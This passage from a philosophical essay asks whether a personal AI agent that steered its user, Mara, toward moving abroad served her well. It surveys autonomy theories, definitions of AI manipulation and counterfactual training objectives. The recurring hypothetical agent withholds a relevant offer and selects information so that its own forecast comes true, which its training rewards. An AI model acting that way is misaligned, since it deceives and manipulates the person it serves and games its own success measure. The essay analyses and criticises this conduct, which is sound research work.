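A defender might say that the clown was not fully informed, because he never learned what his life would have been like with sound legs. But nobody knows what a life they didn't lead would have been like, and Mara will never know this about keeping the workshop. If being informed requires such knowledge, no actual endorsement qualifies. The standard is then what an idealized Mara would approve of, and her own words a year later no longer settle the matter. If being informed requires only the facts a person can obtain, the clown was informed, and a capable agent could help its principal become informed too.

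Howard's remedy is to look at the person's attitudes in every relevant possible future. The clown's father considered only the future in which he broke his son's legs, and ignored the one in which his son grew up with sound legs and was presumably glad of them.

### Being glad of the worse outcome

In all these cases, someone interferes with another person. Harman argues that later gladness can be a poor guide even when nobody has interfered and the gladness is reasonable. Her clearest example is a fourteen-year-old girl considering having a child. If she has one, she will love him and be glad that he exists, and she will be right to feel that way, but it would still have been better for her to wait.

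Harman traces the mistake to a principle about desires that resembles van Fraassen's reflection principle for beliefs. According to this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer it, and that she won't then be in a worse position to know the facts or judge what is valuable. Harman thinks this is false, even if the version for beliefs is true. Beliefs always aim at the truth, which doesn't change for a given matter, but what it is reasonable to prefer does change because it depends partly on whom one loves and who one has become. The girl of fourteen therefore doesn't yet have the mother's reason to be glad.

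Harman applies the same argument to parents who decline a cochlear implant for a deaf baby and later love the adult their child has become. She also thinks it is worse to be deaf than to hear, which Howard disputes, but her case against the principle needs only the weaker claim that the parents are not required, when they decide, to prefer that their baby stay deaf.

How glad someone is afterward doesn't show which choice was better either. In another of Harman's examples, Mary has four children and is only just making ends meet. A fifth would leave her and the other four considerably worse off, but she would be gladder if she made this worse choice. If she had the child, she would find the thought of life without it unbearable, while if she decided against it, she would feel only the mild satisfaction of having been prudent.

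By now Mara may have a partner abroad, or friends she can't imagine life without. She can reasonably prefer the life with these people in it, even if keeping the workshop would have been better for her. Her gladness may therefore be stable, well informed and sensible without showing that the agent chose well.

Someone who thinks a good life consists simply in getting what one wants can resist this argument. Harman notes that on such a view, later satisfaction can itself make a choice the right one. But Mara might have been just as glad a year later if she had kept the workshop. The view then implies, oddly, that an agent would have served her by steering her toward either leaving or staying. How well the agent predicted her wishes would hardly matter, provided it could bring her to approve, and this removes the reason for having it predict her reflective wishes.

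### Ordinary changes of mind

Harman accepts that later gladness is normally a good sign that a choice is right. When she stays in to write, the evening's work is the better choice, which explains both why she should do it and why she will be glad she did. She lists several exceptions, including gladness that comes from misleading evidence, from attachment to someone, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. All three could apply to Mara.

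These objections apply much less to most changes of mind. Suppose a lawyer retrains as a teacher after talking to friends who disagree with one another, and five years later is glad she did. Nobody selected what she heard to fit a forecast, and if teaching had suited her badly, she would probably have noticed. Her approval doesn't prove that the change was good, but we would need a specific reason to set it aside, and her younger self's surprise at the change wouldn't be such a reason.

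The view is also right that a settled later judgment deserves respect, though mainly as a guide to what should happen next. If Mara's agent came to suspect that it had steered her, it would be wrong to start steering her back toward the workshop. She lives abroad now and wants to stay, and the agent has to work with those wishes. But they don't settle whether it acted well in those six weeks, or whether its makers should let it treat the next principal the same way. Harman makes a similar point about deafness. She thinks people can value someone as he is and still choose differently for the next child.

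## The view that endorsement must be reached in the right way

The patient in Rawls's example approves of his treatment, and the lawyer who retrained as a teacher approves of her change of career. Most people would trust her approval more than his because of how each came to approve. *Historical* accounts of autonomy build on this reaction. Autonomy means governing oneself by one's own values, and on these accounts, whether a value is a person's own depends partly on how they acquired it.

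Philosophers often argue for such accounts with "psychological twins", as Weimer (2009) explains in *Beyond History*. The twins have the same beliefs, values and abilities, but one developed them in the ordinary way, while brainwashers implanted them in the other against her will. If only the first is autonomous, the difference must lie in their pasts. Mara could have a twin who reached 0.8 by talking to friends and spending weekends at the workbench. A year later, both say they are glad, in the same words. A historical account gives us a reason to trust the twin more, but it has to explain what was wrong with Mara's six weeks.

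### Christman: would she disown the wish?

John Christman proposed an influential historical account of autonomy in 1991, and Mele quotes its three conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993). A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if all three hold. First, she did not resist the desire's development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Second, her lack of resistance is not explained by anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

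Christman later asked instead how the person would react to learning where the attitude came from. His *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* describes a revolutionary who has suppressed the memory of being kidnapped and tortured. If she is devoted to the cause only because of that experience, and would disavow her devotion if she learned this, her autonomy is in doubt. To disavow it, she would have to feel alienated from it, as though it were an outside force, and want to be rid of it. Mild regret would not be enough.

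The test is how a person would feel about the attitude itself, given its history, rather than about the history. Christman's *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993) gives the example of someone who loves being able to play the piano but hates the methods of the teacher who made it possible.

Suppose a friend gets hold of the agent's records and shows Mara everything, including the neighbor's interest. If this happens in the sixth week, before she has signed anything, she may feel that someone has talked her into leaving and reject the idea, so her wish fails the test. If it happens a year later, she may be furious with the agent but still want to stay where she is, like the pianist, so her wish passes. The agent did the same things in both cases, but Mara has changed by the later date.

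Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, objects that the test is too weak because only deep alienation counts against an attitude. If reading the records left Mara with nagging doubts about the move but no urge to repudiate it, she would pass the test.

### Mele: did it bypass her judgment?

Alfred Mele, another American philosopher, looks at what the process did to the person. According to his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, which Weimer quotes at length, an attitude isn't authentically someone's own if they are compelled to have it. This can happen when the attitude forms in a way that bypasses their capacities for controlling their mental life, such as their ability to assess and revise their values, and they are practically unable to shed it as a result.

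Mele allows two exceptions. The bypassing doesn't count if the person arranged it, as when someone hires a hypnotist to make them dislike cigarettes. An attitude also doesn't count as compelled if the person already had other attitudes that would support identifying with it, unless the person can't shed those other attitudes and acquired them through bypassing they didn't request.

Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, discusses the related question of when people are responsible for what they do. In one of his stories, an exceptionally kind person, who worked hard to become so, wakes up with the values of a ruthless killer after someone altered her overnight. Mele argues that she isn't responsible for acting on them. His condition is negative, requiring only that no recent manipulation has transformed the person's values suddenly and radically without their consent.

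Mara's six weeks look very different. She weighed what the agent told her, using her capacities for judgment throughout, although on material it had selected. She can probably also shed the wish, at least before she moves, if the agent's influence fades between conversations. So neither part of Mele's condition clearly applies. This doesn't clear the agent, because Mele doesn't claim to have listed every way in which an attitude can fail to be one's own. The agent left out the neighbor, which one could call bypassing her capacity for *informed* reflection, but in that sense any adviser who leaves something out bypasses the judgment of the person they advise.

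In the sixth week, then, Christman's test can count against Mara's wish while Mele's doesn't. The reverse can also happen. Suppose instead that Mara has never had any interest in living abroad until someone secretly gives her a drug that causes an unshakable wish to go. When she learns about the drug, she says it was the best thing that ever happened to her. If the drug didn't also distort her reflection, her wish passes Christman's test but counts as compelled under Mele's.

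The real Mara would have ended at 0.3 on her own, so she already sees some value in leaving. Nearly everyone who is torn between two options has values that support each. Mele's second exception could therefore excuse even an implanted wish when a person is torn, which is when people are easiest to steer.

Weimer thinks that a good origin isn't enough either. He builds on Mele's example of an addiction specialist who decides, after careful thought, to become addicted to heroin to study the experience. When she later judges that she should stop, she can't. Weimer adds a second addict, who could stop if she judged it best but can no longer think the question through. He concludes that a person must remain able to notice when new evidence calls for reconsidering an attitude, and to act on the result. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* similarly associates flourishing with commitments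 that are revisable as well as informed and endorsed on reflection.

If we look only at how Mara's wish began, we can easily miss a problem that matters under this requirement. The agent has taught her to treat missing the workbench as grief, so she no longer recognizes it as a sign that leaving may not suit her. Her wish may be less her own after a year than it was in the sixth week, even though she has had longer to think about it.

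### When the agent also explains what it did

The result of Christman's test depends on how Mara would react to an adequate description of how her wish arose. In practice she would probably get that description from the agent, which has the only complete record. The agent could tell her, "I kept things simple while you were grieving," or "I left out the neighbor because he didn't fit what I expected you to decide." Both might be true, but she would react to them very differently.

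The agent can influence Mara's standards too. Weimer argues that Christman's test will have trouble with the psychological twins, because a person's reaction to her history depends on the mind she has now. Brainwashers could also implant indifference to brainwashing. Mara's agent might do something milder, such as persuading her over the years that everyone needs a push now and then.

Christman anticipated part of this problem. He rules out reflection under the influence of factors that guarantee a particular result, such as drugs, intimidation, or an education that leaves little room for questions. This would not rule out an agent that raised the chance of Mara approving from 40% to 90%, since her approval would still not be guaranteed. In a 2009 version of his account, which Quante quotes, the test is how the person would respond to sustained reflection "over a variety of conditions". Like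 pausing Mara's talks with the agent, varying the conditions helps only if the agent's influence wears off.

Ruling out all influence on her reflection would go too far, because it would also rule out her brother's. We need a way to tell which influences distort reflection. If they are the ones she would reject on reflection, the same question arises about that further reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes this regress and the worry behind it, that a manipulated person's reflective judgments may be as tainted as their decisions. Philosophers usually respond by adding requirements on how the reflection comes about, as Christman does, but someone then has to judge whether the reflection meets them.

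Christman relied on the person's own point of view because his subject was political legitimacy. He distinguished two reasons for letting people speak for themselves. One is that they know themselves best, which he thought psychology had cast serious doubt on. The other is that it is up to them which values they live by, whether or not they understand where those values came from. The second is a good reason for Mara's family to respect her decision to stay abroad. But it doesn't justify the agent's logging her approval as a correct prediction, because the agent is then claiming to know what she wanted.

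### Insight or mind-hacking

Influence can be hard to classify even when we know exactly what happened. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith asks how to distinguish legitimate persuasion from what he calls mind-hacking. Where there is an independent truth, we can appeal to it, so we know something has gone wrong if a fiery orator named Bob convinces you that two plus two is five. It is much harder to tell whether something has gone wrong if he changes what you care about.

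Carlsmith considers a test that he credits to discussion with Carl Shulman. Under this test, persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. For example, if Bob could convince you of anything, the fact that he convinced you of a particular view doesn't support that view.

Mara's agent does badly on this test. In the earlier six-week calculation with lasting influence, its forecast of 0.8 took her to about 0.79. A forecast of 0.1 would have taken her to about 0.10. (Researchers could check this in practice by giving agents opposite forecasts.)

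Carlsmith gives two reasons why the test can't settle the matter. First, it rules out too much. People grow attached to the town they grew up in and would have grown attached to a different one in the same way, but few of us think this makes love of one's home town a kind of brainwashing. Second, it allows too much, because some messages may distort a person's values through their particular content, so that no other message would have had the same effect.

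Carlsmith illustrates the second difficulty with a novel that contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns, to her dismay, that it would convert her too. She might regard the book as a form of brainwashing, or as revealing a more compelling way of life. After reading it she would take the second view, so her approval then wouldn't show which view was correct. Carlsmith notes that being able to predict her conversion doesn't settle the question either.

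An agent that knew about the novel could predict with equal confidence that its altruistic principal would be grateful for a copy and that, without one, the principal would be glad to have remained an altruist. Both predictions would be correct, but neither would give the agent a reason to hand over the book.

A good argument against slavery should convince everyone, whatever they thought before, and we don't call that mind-hacking. So we can't identify mind-hacking just by asking whether the result depends on the reader. If the novel makes egoists of everyone, we can't infer from a reader's conversion what that reader was like before, but the same is true of a reader convinced by the argument against slavery.

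The home-town objection has less force in the case of Mara's agent than it has in general. Carlsmith points out that people usually distrust content-independent persuasion partly because it doesn't track the truth, and that this reason no longer applies if there is no independent truth about what to value. But the agent claims to have found out what Mara wanted, which nobody claims of a home town. A process that would have led her to whichever answer the agent predicted can't show which answer was hers.

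Carlsmith also considers letting idealized attitudes choose the right process of reflection, and objects that "self-ratification is too cheap", since very different processes could each win the approval of the person they produce. (He doubts more generally that any way of idealizing a person is privileged.)

### What counts as manipulation by an AI

Researchers who study AI systems have tried to define manipulation in measurable terms, but they have no agreed philosophical theory to start from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* reports that philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, but disagree about what lies between the two.

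In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues sort the proposed definitions of manipulation by four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. There is an *incentive* if influencing people raises the system's score in training. There is *intent* if we can understand the system as planning how its behavior will affect some objective. *Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.

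Each criterion has problems. A system may never act on an incentive, and there is no agreed way to measure intent. A person may know that a system is running without knowing how it makes decisions or what its training rewarded, and it isn't clear which kind of ignorance makes influence covert. Judgments of harm depend on values. Falsehood isn't on the list because people can also be manipulated with true statements. Carroll and colleagues give the example of telling someone about real plane crashes to keep them from boarding a flight.

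Suppose Mara's agent had been completely open. In the first week, it tells her it expects her to sell, explains why, and offers to arrange the coming weeks to help her get past her grief. It means well and believes what it says.

This agent may still have an incentive, because training can reward it for making its predictions come true whatever its motives. It probably has intent in the sense defined above, since it chooses its questions for their effect on her. But its influence is hardly covert, and Carroll and colleagues hold that a person who knows about an attempt to influence her and meaningfully assents to it is being persuaded, not manipulated. Whether the agent harms her depends on whether she would have been better off without its influence, and we had hoped to learn that from her approval.

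Under a definition that required all four criteria, the open agent would therefore not be manipulating Mara, even if it moved her from 0.3 to 0.8. The agent's openness is also limited by what it knows. It believes she was heading for 0.8 anyway, so it can't tell her how far it is moving her.

Several recent definitions also fail to cover this agent. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy, and Mara's agent doesn't subvert them deliberately. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) requires a hidden objective that the user hasn't consented to, and treats whether the influence benefits the user as a separate question. Even the original agent, which never mentioned the neighbor, might fall outside this definition, because it hid its methods but pursued the objective Mara wanted it to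 have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments so that people "authentically endorse" their new beliefs. This contrast is reasonable, but it doesn't help us decide whether Mara's endorsement is authentic.

Other recent work depends less on what the system intends. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) points out that influence with a good aim, such as healthier behavior, may still use manipulative means. It also raises the question of whether we can call a system's output manipulative when no human intended the influence. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that which changes in a user's moral preferences an AI should follow depends on what caused them. It suggests giving weight to preferences that people form after deliberating over all the information presented to them. Mara deliberated over everything the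 agent presented, so this standard would also need to cover the choice of what to present.

Kanwal and Tran propose a condition called *epistemic integrity*, under which an AI system must not, on average, increase the error in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. The condition doesn't depend on the system's motives or secrecy. Suppose that keeping the workshop would really cost Mara $2,000 a year once the neighbor paid rent. She first guessed $4,000, and after hearing so much about the roof she now guesses $7,000. Her error has grown from $2,000 to $5,000, which counts against the agent even if it was sincere and told her only true things. If her guess had stayed at $4,000, the agent would have met this minimum condition despite keeping quiet about the neighbor. The condition covers only factual errors, so it doesn't apply to influence on how much the workshop matters to her.

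### Asking in advance how one may be changed

Another approach lets people decide for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of preference. A *meta-preference* is a preference about one's own preferences, such as wishing that one enjoyed exercise. A *preference-change preference* is about how one's preferences change. Someone might be happy for a conversation with friends to change their tastes, but not for a subliminal message to make the same change.

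Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that people's preferences about their own preferences should set the limits on how a system may influence them. Preventing a system from changing anyone would block changes that people want. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, so a system that gradually got him to like them would be changing him in a way he wants. They suggest that a system could tell users how a recommendation is likely to change them and ask for consent first, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. Unlike Carroll and colleagues, they think that people can be manipulated even when they know what is happening.

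The advantage of this proposal is that Mara would answer before the six weeks began, so those conversations could not have shaped her answer. She might say that she is willing to hear arguments for leaving but doesn't want anyone to talk her out of missing her father.

Ashton and Franklin concede that a system could first change people's meta-preferences and then change their preferences with permission. They expect meta-preferences to be more stable but leave open how hard they would be to change. Mara's agent has had years to influence her, so even her answers in the first week may partly reflect that influence. Her early answers could also be unwise. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. A rule against questioning her grief might keep Mara from getting help she needs.

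Asking for consent also fails when the agent is sincere. The agent is supposed to ask whenever it expects to change what Mara wants. But it thinks she already wants to leave, underneath her grief, and that it is only helping her see this, so it has no reason to ask.

Rules about methods avoid this difficulty, because the agent can follow them without knowing what Mara would have decided. She could ask it to tell her about every serious option it learns of and, for each person it finds who loved moving abroad, to find another who regretted it. An agent that said nothing about the neighbor would have broken the first rule, even if it sincerely believed she wanted to go.

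## The view that the standard is what the principal would have concluded without the agent

Mara's agent could follow every rule about methods and still be wrong about what she wanted. On another view, its forecast is right only if it matches what she would have concluded without the agent. The agent predicted 0.8 and she would have ended at 0.3, so its error was 0.5, and her answers after six weeks of steering cannot reduce it.

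This standard is attractive because the agent can't move it. In the earlier calculation, where training penalized the squared gap between the forecast p and Mara's final position, the agent did best to steer her hard. Suppose that training instead penalizes the gap between the forecast and her unsteered conclusion b. With the same cost of influence, ck², the loss is then

(p − b)² + ck²,

which is smallest at k = 0. Influence takes effort and gains the agent nothing.

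The agent also becomes readier to admit a mistake. Before, three hasty actions were enough to make it prefer steering Mara to revising its forecast. Now it would take thirteen to make it keep a bad forecast, because keeping one carries a penalty of 0.25 and each action adds only 0.02 to the penalty for revising. Even then, it wouldn't steer her toward the forecast.

Nobody can observe what the principal would have concluded without the agent, so the agent's makers have to estimate it or define the agent's goal in terms of it. Researchers have proposed several ways of doing so.

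### The inaction baseline

To say that an AI system influenced someone, we have to compare what happened with a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use the *inaction baseline*, which is how the person's wishes would have developed had the system done nothing. In their model of changing reward functions, a system that always does nothing produces a probability distribution over the person's future states of mind. A system influences the person if its actions produce any other distribution.

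This definition doesn't depend on intent, so a system that acted at random would still influence people if its actions changed them. Natural change doesn't count as influence, so if Mara's grief eases in its own time, the agent has not influenced her. The baseline is a distribution because people left to themselves can develop in more than one way, and Mara's 0.3 is best understood as the middle of a range.

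Carroll and colleagues compare three objectives that use this baseline. As before, R(a; θ) is the score a person gives action a in state of mind θ. Let ν₀, ν₁, … be the states they would have passed through if the system had done nothing. (Scores can also depend on the person's circumstances, which the formulas leave out.)

The *natural-shift* objective scores each action by the state of mind the person would have been in at that moment without the system:

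R(a₀; ν₀) + R(a₁; ν₁) + … + R(aₙ₋₁; νₙ₋₁),

averaged over the ways their mind might have developed. This has an advantage over scoring everything by the person's initial wishes. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system meets him. Judged by his initial wishes, the best policy is to show him conspiracy theories forever. But left alone, he would return to his natural state after one step, so the natural-shift objective scores the first push at +100 and every later one at −100. The system pushes once and then stops.

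The *constrained* objective uses real-time reward but allows only policies that give the actual states of mind exactly the same probabilities as the natural ones. The system may serve whatever the person wants at each moment, as long as it doesn't change how those wants develop.

The third objective rests on *unambiguous desirability*. For every state of mind σ that the person could reach, the policy must do at least as well as inaction:

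total score by σ under the policy ≥ total score by σ under inaction.

Among the policies that pass, the system picks one where any improvement for one version of the person would make things worse for another. Carroll and colleagues connect their condition to the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's test for nudges, in which a person should agree both before and after a nudge that it is beneficial. Their condition extends the test to long series of actions and to every self the person might become.

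### Unwanted influence under the natural-shift objective

The natural-shift objective removes any gain from making a person easier to please, but it leaves other reasons to change them. Derek, for example, longs to be a poet but would dislike the life. If his assistant does nothing, he keeps his ambition and never acts on it, so he is ambitious at every step of the inaction baseline. The assistant therefore pushes the actual Derek into poetry, as it did when designers chose his ambitious self as the standard, and his later unhappiness doesn't count.

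Something similar could happen to Mara. The Mara who would have ended at 0.3 without the agent wants the workshop to do well, so an agent that followed her wishes might fill the order book for years ahead. If the actual Mara came to hate running a business, the agent would have no reason to stop.

The natural-shift objective also gives a bad result in Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example. A reader who gets only ordinary news never learns to distrust clickbait. The objective scores every recommendation as that trusting reader would, so the best policy is to recommend clickbait forever. A far-sighted system trained on real-time reward would mostly avoid it. Ignoring a system's effects on people's wishes removes an incentive to manipulate people, but it also removes an incentive to avoid harming them.

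In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) develop a closely related method and explain when it is safe. They call a part of the world *delicate* if what we want for it is hard to specify and deliberate action can easily harm it, as with a person's preferences. Their method scores each action as though the delicate part had developed as it would have after some default action. They prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control the delicate part, though the agent may still change it as a side effect.

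The method is therefore safe only if people's preferences are also *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while many influences pull them in different directions. But an agent that talks with Mara every day and arranges her calls may outweigh the other influences on her. Carroll and colleagues doubt that many real settings are stable, and cite the simulated recommender system in Farquhar and colleagues' paper as evidence.

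The method also needs a number that is hard to get, because it combines what happens after one action with the wishes the person would have had after another, and only one of the two can be observed. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments can't identify such effects beyond a single time step, so the developers have to calculate them from a causal model.

If the agent supplies that model, the standard can fail to detect steering. Mara's agent estimates that she would have reached 0.8 without being steered. By that estimate, its forecast has no error, and her arrival at 0.8 looks like natural development. If she drifted toward 0.3, the agent would conclude that something had interfered with her. The standard is independent of the agent only if someone else estimates her unsteered conclusion.

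### How the stricter objectives lead to inaction

The constrained objective and unambiguous desirability both keep the assistant from pushing Derek into poetry, and both protect Bob. But they also leave Diana, the tired woman with the AI trainer, scrolling on her phone. Nudging her would violate the constraint by changing her state of mind, and it isn't unambiguously desirable because the tired Diana objects to it. Carroll and colleagues worked out the best policies for five examples. Doing nothing is optimal in all five under the constrained objective, if we count showing ordinary news as the recommender's way of doing nothing, and it is the result in four under unambiguous desirability.

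The constraint is so strict because most useful help changes what a person wants. If the agent told Mara that the neighbor would rent half the workshop, she would probably lean further toward keeping it. Unless she would have heard about the offer anyway, the agent would have to keep it from her, even though she would certainly want to know.

Unambiguous desirability leads to inaction for a different reason. It gives every reachable version of the person a veto, including versions that only manipulation could produce. Bob would never become a conspiracy theorist if the system left him alone, but the conspiracy theorist he could become still has a veto over what the system does. Mara could presumably reach either 0.05 or 0.95, and almost nothing the agent could do about the workshop would please both versions of her. Kanwal and Tran conclude that a test this cautious is trivial without further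 assumptions about which changes in a person count as improvements.

The test does permit action when every version of a person agrees that the present situation is the worst one. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could persuade them of either. Each future Taylor would prefer their own career, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying undecided is worse, so the test permits the system to persuade Taylor to take either one. If every version of Mara hated indecision most of all, her agent could pass the test while steering her to 0.8.

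Influence that makes someone miserable can also pass the unanimity test. In one of the five examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one less than he aims for, so an AI system can get him to two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. This passes the test even though his rating of his situation falls from −1 to −5 once he is anxious. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess.

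### What would have been in the envelope

Armstrong and colleagues apply the idea to how an agent learns its goal. Suppose we tell a new agent to maximize whatever reward function someone put in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can't influence what it learns, because the contents are already fixed. If we tell it to maximize whatever the envelope contains an hour from now, it can put in a reward function of its own. But suppose we tell it to maximize what the envelope would have contained in an hour if we had never turned it on. The agent can still put in its own message, but it learns nothing from doing so about what would otherwise have been there.

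Any learning process can be converted in this way. The designers choose a default policy π₀ for the agent. For each way the world might be, μ, they consider the histories H that would follow if the agent acted on the default, and what the original learning process would conclude from each:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(H | π₀, μ) P(R | H).

On this view, the right answer is what the principal would have concluded without the agent, so nothing the agent actually does can change it. The agent can only learn more about which world it is in.

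Armstrong and colleagues tested this with the simulated child who can ask either parent about a career. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so the correct goal was whatever she would say. They trained an ordinary agent and a counterfactual agent 1,000 times in each of four situations. The table gives the average reward under the best policy each agent learned.

| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent, by its own count | Ordinary agent, by the correct goal | Counterfactual agent |
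|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either, independently | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, equally likely to be either | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first two situations, the counterfactual agent already knows what the mother would say, so it goes to the money or the stethoscope without asking. In the third it doesn't know, so it walks the extra distance to ask her. The ordinary agent asks the father because he is closer, but his answer is wrong half the time. When the parents always agree, both agents ask the father and do equally well.

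The counterfactual agent therefore still has a reason to ask questions. It could read Mara's old letters or ask how she felt after a day at the workbench, because her answers would help it work out what she would have concluded. It would gain nothing by leading her toward an answer, and a leading question would make her reply harder to interpret.

But the mother's answer was correct only because the researchers had made walking to her the default. If they had chosen the father, his answer would have been correct. The method protects a goal from the agent's later actions without showing that the goal is good. Armstrong and colleagues also note that designers would have to define many things in advance, including "asking" and "parent". For Mara, they would need to define her conclusion, for example as what she would have told her brother at the end of the six weeks.

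### Deliberation and competition

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a broader way to protect people's reflection. He distinguishes deliberation, in which people work out what they want and settle their disagreements, from competition, which includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. Competition changes the people who take part in it, and he worries that AI will speed it up until it disrupts deliberation. He suggests separating the two, because stopping all competition while people think would be very hard. AI systems would earn, bargain and defend on people's behalf, while the people deliberated at their own pace and later told the systems how to use what they had gained.

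Christiano was thinking mainly about whole societies over long periods, but a personal agent could do something similar for one person. Mara's agent could patch the roof, keep the foreign employer interested and hold off the buyers, so that neither option expired while she thought. It would not take part in her thinking. In the story, it did nearly the opposite and acted before she had decided.

Christiano admits that persuasion doesn't fit neatly on either side. People need to talk with one another to deliberate well, because others know things they don't and can show them good arguments. But the same conversations let each person filter the facts and play on the other's fears. He suggests that people might deliberate separately for a long time, or agree in advance to avoid certain kinds of manipulation, but he expects the result to be messy and doesn't think aligning AI with its users'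 intentions would solve the problem. Mara's agent is equally hard to place, because its conversations with her both helped her think and let it steer her thinking.

He also sees a downside to shielding deliberation too much. Competition acts as a check on people's thinking, because those with badly mistaken beliefs tend to lose out. If the agent paid for every repair and kept every offer open for years, Mara might never learn what keeping the workshop involves.

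### When unaided reflection goes badly

A person left alone may reason poorly. Someone with an addiction may go on endorsing it, and an agent that held to the inaction baseline would then help preserve it. Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how far a system may move people from a baseline. They think no intervention is a suitable baseline for limiting manipulation, except where a person's existing preferences reflect harm such as addiction or discrimination. In those cases, protecting the person's agency may require intervening.

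Even without the agent, other people would influence the principal. Suppose that a developer who wants the site calls Mara every week, and that she would have ended at 0.9 if her agent had kept quiet. Taken literally, the view implies that 0.9 is the right forecast and that her agent would move her away from the standard by warning her about the developer.

A defender can answer that the standard applies only to an agent's predictions. Then 0.9 is what Mara would have concluded, and the agent may still have good reasons to warn her. This answer is consistent, but it means that matching her unsteered conclusion no longer shows that the agent served her. A defender who wants a match to show both that the prediction was right and that the agent served her has to exclude the developer's calls from the baseline, which is then no longer simply what would have happened without the agent.

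### After years with an agent

Suppose Mara has had her agent for ten years. If she had never had one, she might have different friends and a different job, and the question of moving abroad might never have come up. If someone switches the agent off today, Mara keeps the opinions it helped her form.

These two comparisons can produce different results. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment from before the 2018 US election in which researchers took randomly chosen users off Facebook. Those users consumed less news, became less politically polarized and reported greater well-being. The experiment measured how people changed after leaving Facebook, which may not be how they would have turned out if they had never joined. Research on whether social media algorithms amplify certain content has a similar problem. According to Carroll and colleagues, researchers have compared these algorithms with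 a newest-first feed, other recommender systems, random recommendations and no platform at all, and they still disagree about which baseline is best.

The best reply is to pick a date before the decision came up and ask only what Mara would have concluded if the agent had stayed out of this one matter from then on, while still handling her taxes and travel. This narrower question has a reasonably definite answer, but asking it means counting all of the agent's earlier influence as part of who she is.

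Resetting the baseline also creates a loophole. Suppose a rule lets the agent move Mara at most 0.1 from her baseline each year, and each year's baseline starts from her current position. The agent can then move her from 0.3 to 0.8 in five years without breaking the rule. Kanwal and Tran limit both the gap between the person and the baseline at every moment and the sum of the gaps over the whole period. The change would violate these limits if the baseline stayed fixed. Measured from 0.3, the yearly gaps would be 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, which add up to 1.5. Carroll and colleagues recommend more caution about influence where no sensible baseline exists.

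### Advisers who know more

The strict version of the view would also keep people from learning. Without help, Lonnie would have gone on wanting milk, so telling him that he is dehydrated moves him away from that conclusion. Kanwal and Tran found that students' preferences about their education can rest on inaccurate folk theories, and that correcting the theories changes the preferences. A tutor that had to leave its students with the preferences they would have had without it could not correct those theories.

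But the baseline doesn't have to be solitude. Kanwal and Tran let it vary with the setting, and suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor. Mara's 0.3 wasn't a solitary conclusion either, since she would have talked to friends and spent weekends at the workbench. A better baseline would be good deliberation with help from people other than the agent. She might talk to her brother, the neighbor, an accountant, and two people who had moved abroad, one of whom regretted it. (Deliberative polls, which give members of the public balanced information and time to discuss it, come close to this in practice.)

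Suppose she would then have ended at 0.45. On this baseline, the agent may tell her about the leaking roof, because the accountant would have raised it. It must not leave out the neighbor, because she would have heard from him directly. Lonnie's helper may tell him to drink water, as any doctor would.

When the agent knows something that none of the other advisers know, it could tell all of them and let them discuss it with Mara. The baseline would then include the agent's knowledge without its emphasis, provided that the agent passes on everything relevant and not just the facts that fit its forecast.

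The choice of advisers can also determine the answer, as the choice of default parent did in the experiment. If the agent chose them, it could fill the list with people who love living abroad. Mara could choose them herself before the agent makes its forecast, but two equally sensible groups might still lead her to different conclusions, say 0.45 and 0.6. The agent's forecast of 0.8 would be wrong by either standard, but if it had predicted 0.5, it would be unclear under this view whether the forecast was right.

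## The view that there is no settled idealized self to predict

If two equally sensible groups of advisers would lead Mara to different answers, one to 0.45 and the other to 0.6, she may have a true answer that at least one group missed, or she may not have an answer yet. On the second view, reflection is partly how people form their values, not just how they discover them. Different sound ways of reflecting may then lead to different answers, and there was no single idealized Mara for her agent to predict.

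The view is most plausible for large, unfamiliar decisions. Lonnie would end up wanting water however he thought about it.

### Preferences that form when someone asks

Psychologists have found that people often form a preference only when someone asks them for one. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, repeats a story about three baseball umpires discussing how they judge pitches. The first calls them as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." The research Slovic reviews supports the third umpire's view as an account of preferences.

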